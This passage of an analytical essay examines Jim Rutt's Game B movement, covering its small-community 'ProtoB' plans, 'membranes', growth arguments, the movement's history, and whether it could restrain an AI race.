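Hall explained why group size matters. People in a small group deal with one another repeatedly, so someone who cheats suffers for it later, whereas among strangers cheating is often the best move. But repeated dealings can keep neighbours honest and still fail to restrain an AI race, as the two-developer example illustrates. If nobody ever trusts a cheat again, caution is the better choice at ordinary stakes as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. At the higher stakes of AI, that chance has to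 be above 78 percent, and a developer with a decisive lead might never have to play another round.

Rutt didn't want to return to primitive technology, so the communities would have to work together to get the benefits of scale. His model was the internet, where a simple shared protocol lets very different networks exchange data. Communities would agree on similarly simple, shared rules for trade, perhaps with their own currency, and for moving between communities. Denizen's host gave the example of health care. One community could provide basic treatment and rely on Game A hospitals for the rest, and several together might run their own insurance.

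ProtoBs are the early communities that would try this inside Game A. Rutt said there was no formula for them. One might share income equally, another partly and a third not at all, and the arrangements that worked would spread. He said ProtoBs, unlike eco-villages, would not remain one-offs for long, because their founders would design them from the start to work together. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 065*, an undated conversation with the philosopher Alexander Bard, he said every ProtoB would live within nature's limits, repair some of the damage already done, and reject the return on money as its measure of value.

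According to Future Thinkers, another podcast that interviewed Rutt, he also requires that the design have families with small children at its core and allow for communities that fail. Hall gave Denizen a good reason for including families: childless people in their twenties risk little by moving in together, but parents who bring their children will watch closely and won't tolerate much nonsense.

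### Membranes

A "membrane" is the boundary of a community, with rules that, like a cell membrane, let only some things in or out. One membrane can sit inside another. Rutt took the idea from *Signals and Boundaries*, a book by the computer scientist John Holland. He told Bard that a ProtoB might ban smartphones, so that residents handed theirs in at the gate and got them back when they left. Amish and Mennonite communities already make such choices, each for itself.

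His best example came from his daughter, who wondered how to refuse a phone to a seven-year-old whose friends all had one and used it to arrange their social lives. This is a small multipolar trap, in which each family gives in because the others have. If every family inside the membrane agrees to wait until eighteen, no child loses friends by waiting.

The example shows how Game B could end a trap, since phones in the next town do little harm to a child who has none. But a membrane would not keep out a virus designed with AI. The method also does not require a new civilization. In 2018, France banned pupils up to about fifteen from using phones at school.

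Bard added that people must be free to leave, or the community becomes totalitarian. In *EP 337 Worldviews*, early in 2026, Rutt told Philip Rosedale, creator of the virtual world Second Life, that a small voluntary group could make its rules as strict as its members liked while society as a whole stayed diverse. Rosedale replied that Second Life's users had built such groups, some with police who could evict people, and that no single troublemaker had done much harm to the whole in twenty years. That is encouraging, but a family whose home, work and friends are all in one ProtoB would find it much harder to leave than a Second Life user, who can log out.

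### The fifth attractor

In complexity science, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into. Rutt called Game B the "fifth attractor". Rowson lists the other four as neo-feudalism, neo-fascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse, which might result from environmental damage or from causes inside the system.

Game B is the only future on this list that most people would want, but the list leaves out a repaired version of the present order. Rutt allowed for something like it in March 2024, when he told Crowe in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231* that people usually muddle through and do what they must at the last minute. His argument against a repair is that an economy that needs exponential growth can't last on a finite planet, so the list is complete only if no reform could remove that need.

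### Winning without force

Game B is supposed to replace Game A because people prefer it. Rowson quotes the wiki as saying that Game B would outcompete exploitative systems through "manifest appeal" and voluntary participation. On The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019, Rutt guessed that its secret weapon might be conviviality, the pleasure of living closely with other people. He suspected that many would give up the BMW and the rat race for it. Hall cited work by Joe Edelman, a member of the original group, who had asked people to record what fulfilled them and found that a potluck picnic beat a fancy dinner or an expensive holiday.

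Rutt needed this to be true because he wanted people to consume far less. He told Bard that preaching sacrifice would fail, and recalled that a modest rise in diesel tax had set off mass protests in France. He preferred what Peter Wang, another member of the movement, called the "three, three transition", in which people use a third as much energy and material and are inwardly three times as well off. Rutt thought shared property, regular holidays and singing together might achieve this.

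The number three was a guess, and it is hard to apply literally to life satisfaction, because Americans already rate their lives at nearly 7 out of 10 on average and can't triple that score. The cut in consumption may also be too small. Rutt told Denizen that Americans would need to take 80 percent less from the earth, leaving them with a fifth of what they use now, and Europeans perhaps 60 percent less.

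Hall argued that Game B could start tiny and still win, because people who trust one another innovate faster. In 2019 he illustrated this with a Game A that starts with a power of 1,000,000 and grows by 100,000 at each step, and a Game B that starts with 10,000 and grows by 10 percent at each step. With these numbers, Game B overtakes Game A at the 71st step.

The result depends on assuming that only Game B compounds, though Rutt's main complaint about Game A was that it grows exponentially. Since 100,000 is 10 percent of a million, Game A stays a hundred times as powerful as Game B if it keeps growing at that rate. Even if Game A grows at only 5 percent, Game B needs about 99 steps to catch up.

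The argument then depends on whether Game B would innovate faster. Hall thought it would, because bonuses and hierarchy distract people from creative work. This may be partly true, but the companies that built the leading AI models have managers and pay their researchers extremely well.

### Technology and growth

Hall told Denizen that Game B should use technology very carefully. He wanted people to remain a technological species without guaranteeing their own extinction. He was wary of brain implants because a small design flaw could have gigantic effects, and thought it safer to help people recover abilities that were common before farming.

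Rutt put the social side first. He used "coherence" to mean a state in which people who trust one another and share a vocabulary can think together unusually well. He had often reached it with one other person, found it harder with three or four people, and thought it hopeless in a 25-person video call. Software might help larger groups, but he found the attempts so far disappointing. The lack of a working method for larger groups is a serious gap, because the plan depends on many communities thinking well together.

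He distinguished the economy's physical demands, which must shrink, from what he called growth into the microcosm. A phone, for example, contains little material, yet its chips and programs keep improving. He overstated the case when he said that such progress doesn't burden nature at all, since manufacturing causes most of a phone's carbon emissions and its services run in data centres. Hall compared judging an economy by GDP to judging a brain by its size. A brain can also improve through better connections or by working with other brains, and he saw no limit to the growth of meaning.

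### His nearer remedies

Rutt also had advice for people who would be living in Game A for some time. He wanted everyone to have a personal AI agent that would read their feeds first, throw out the sludge and pass on what interested them, along with a few surprises. He compared these agents to spam filters, since spam had seemed about to make email unusable until statistical filters improved. If an agent lets through only 1 percent of the sludge, its producers need a hundred times the response from each item that gets read, and much of it stops being profitable. But AI also makes sludge cheaper to produce, and a hundredfold fall in cost would cancel out the filter's effect, so Rutt expected an arms race.

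In a conversation with Rosedale, Rutt called the agent a defensive membrane and suggested that like-minded people's agents could share what they found with each other. That would save work, but it might also help a group of conspiracy theorists keep out every correction.

Meanwhile he relied on habits such as giving up social media for about six months each year, starting in July. He advised families to agree on a code word in case a scammer imitated one of them, and he thought giving a twelve-year-old TikTok was as bad as giving them cigarettes.

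Rutt proposed replacing the political structure of 1787 with one that brought better people into office. He did not give Crowe a design, but he had earlier written in favour of liquid democracy, in which citizens can vote on each question themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust and take it back at any time. In the title of his essay, which Future Thinkers lists, he recommends paying these delegates. He doubted that Americans would make such a change before a crisis forced them to.

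These remedies fit awkwardly with the rest of his programme. He pitched the agent to young entrepreneurs as a chance to make a trillion dollars, which is a Game A incentive. Constitutional reform is closer to the Emancipation Party than to Game B, which grew out of it. If both remedies worked, people could judge the dangers of AI better and pass laws against them, and there would be less reason to replace the whole system.

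### What became of the movement

The original group had a hundred people at most. Its members tried to build their own online forum from Reddit's code and to raise money from philanthropists, but they fell out badly. One camp wanted to redesign institutions and another wanted people to work on themselves first. Rutt, who leaned towards institutions, later decided that institutional and personal change depended on each other. He told Denizen that the group had never discussed governance because its members assumed it would somehow emerge.

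This is awkward for the theory, because the group was smaller than the Dunbar number and, by Rutt's account, everyone in it was good-hearted. The case shows that a group needs more than small size and good intentions, but it was hardly a test of village life, because the members lived far apart, met every six weeks and did much of their work online.

Rutt ended the project by declaring "spore mode". He asked members to take what they had learned out into the world, like fern spores, which can lie in the ground for decades until conditions suit them.

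Interest in Game B grew in 2018, when people began to discuss it on Twitter and Facebook. Rutt had set up a Facebook group in 2014 for the old members, who posted about once a month. Newcomers found it by searching for the name, and it grew to several thousand members, with around twenty subgroups on topics like parenting and education. Hall thought some of the people spreading the idea were mainly good at marketing, and he worried about "performative Game B", in which people enjoy looking like part of a new civilization and put off the hard work.

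Rutt was the executive producer of the film *An Initiation to Game~B*, according to Clearer Thinking. He also gave small private grants. In *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, Laurenson (2026) recalled that he offered her one in 2024, when she was a struggling single mother, on condition that she keep its source secret.

The communities are much harder to find. Rutt told Denizen that ProtoBs were the most exciting thing happening in Game B, but did not name one where people already lived. With Bard he spoke of starting to design them. In 2024 he was about to interview Rich Bartlett about three months in a shared home, which he considered relevant to Game B ways of living. In 2026 he told Rosedale that the Facebook group was still active, and the conversation's working example of membranes was Second Life. There is no sign of the linked, growing network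 that the plan requires, though some people may have founded ProtoBs without publicity.

Rutt's book hasn't filled the gap either. By the time he spoke to Bard, he had written the introduction, in which he warned readers not to treat the book as scripture. A friend who commented on Rowson's obituary had seen part of a series of essays on Game B early in 2026. The friend thought it made the idea clearer and hoped the family would release what existed. None of it seems to have come out yet.

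### Could Game B restrain an AI race?

Rutt held that a country can't safely slow down while its rivals race. A few thousand people in ProtoBs would not change that, because the laboratories and armies would carry on without them. Neither Crowe nor Denizen's host raised this objection with him, but it follows from his own account of the trap.

Bard said, in answer to a related question, that people copy what works. If a community's children turn out happier without phones, other parents will follow. That could eventually change what voters want and where talented people choose to work. But a laboratory can replace a researcher who leaves, and a government that fears its rival will not disarm just because one community is happier. Game B could restrain the race only after it has won over most of the people in the countries that matter.

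Game B would also have to survive until then. Hall wanted it to avoid the fate of the societies that Game A had absorbed or destroyed. He proposed to do this through superior innovation, but he also insisted that Game B develop wisdom before power. On this view, a community should hold back from dangerous AI, but it may then fall behind neighbours that don't.

The Amish have given up a great deal of technology without being conquered, but the United States protects them. A ProtoB that relied on the same protection would depend on the system it expects to fail. In October 2025 Rutt told Life Itself that Game B's values needed people with a "willing to die" intensity. That intensity might hold a community together under pressure, but it would be little use against a stronger army.

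Game B also faces a threat from inside. Bard had helped stage a debate in which he and others criticized it for ignoring sex and violence. He told Rutt that these forces are never in balance, and that societies that try to suppress them build up pressure until it explodes. Rutt took the problem seriously, estimating that one to three percent of people will break the rules if they can gain by it, or two to four people in a community of 150. In 2019 he said that many earlier attempts had become dictatorships, or so tolerant that nobody took out the rubbish. Hall suggested setting firm limits without anger, as a parent would with a toddler having a tantrum. Rutt replied that there was a lot more work to do.

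### Is it too vague, and too slow?

People who knew Game B most often complained that it was vague. Laurenson, whom the community welcomed in 2013, found its conversations exasperatingly abstract, though she kept meeting interesting people from it. Rutt acknowledged in 2019 that critics saw too much talk and too little action. Hall defended the lack of a definition, arguing that people who are given one tend to stop thinking.

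An exploratory project can reasonably leave its goal open, but it needs some way to tell whether it is making progress. Rutt's plan is more testable in this respect than its critics allow. Anyone could measure how much energy a ProtoB uses, how many families stay for ten years, and whether its best ideas spread to other communities, but there are no published results.

Keeping a community going is the harder problem. Rutt admitted that intentional communities had almost always failed, and Hall blamed founders who cared more about how they presented the community than about its foundations. Israel's kibbutzim did much better, forming a network of well over two hundred communities that has lasted more than a century. But they never attracted more than a small minority of Israelis, and most have given up equal pay.

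Future Thinkers describes Game B as a system for at least hundreds of millions of people. Growing from ten ProtoBs of 150 people each to 300 million people would take about eighteen doublings. If Rutt's estimate of 30 years is right, the population would have to double every 20 months, or every 40 months if it took 60 years. The Amish double about every 20 years, mostly by having large families, and at that pace Game B would need about 350 years to reach 300 million.

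Game B can grow faster through converts than through births, as the Facebook group showed, but joining a group online is much easier than moving a family. Hall came to see the task partly as building lifeboats, to carry people and what they care about through a collapse. Lifeboats need far fewer people than a new civilization, and Game B might manage to build them in 30 years. But they would not prevent the disaster, and they would not help if a superintelligence killed everyone.
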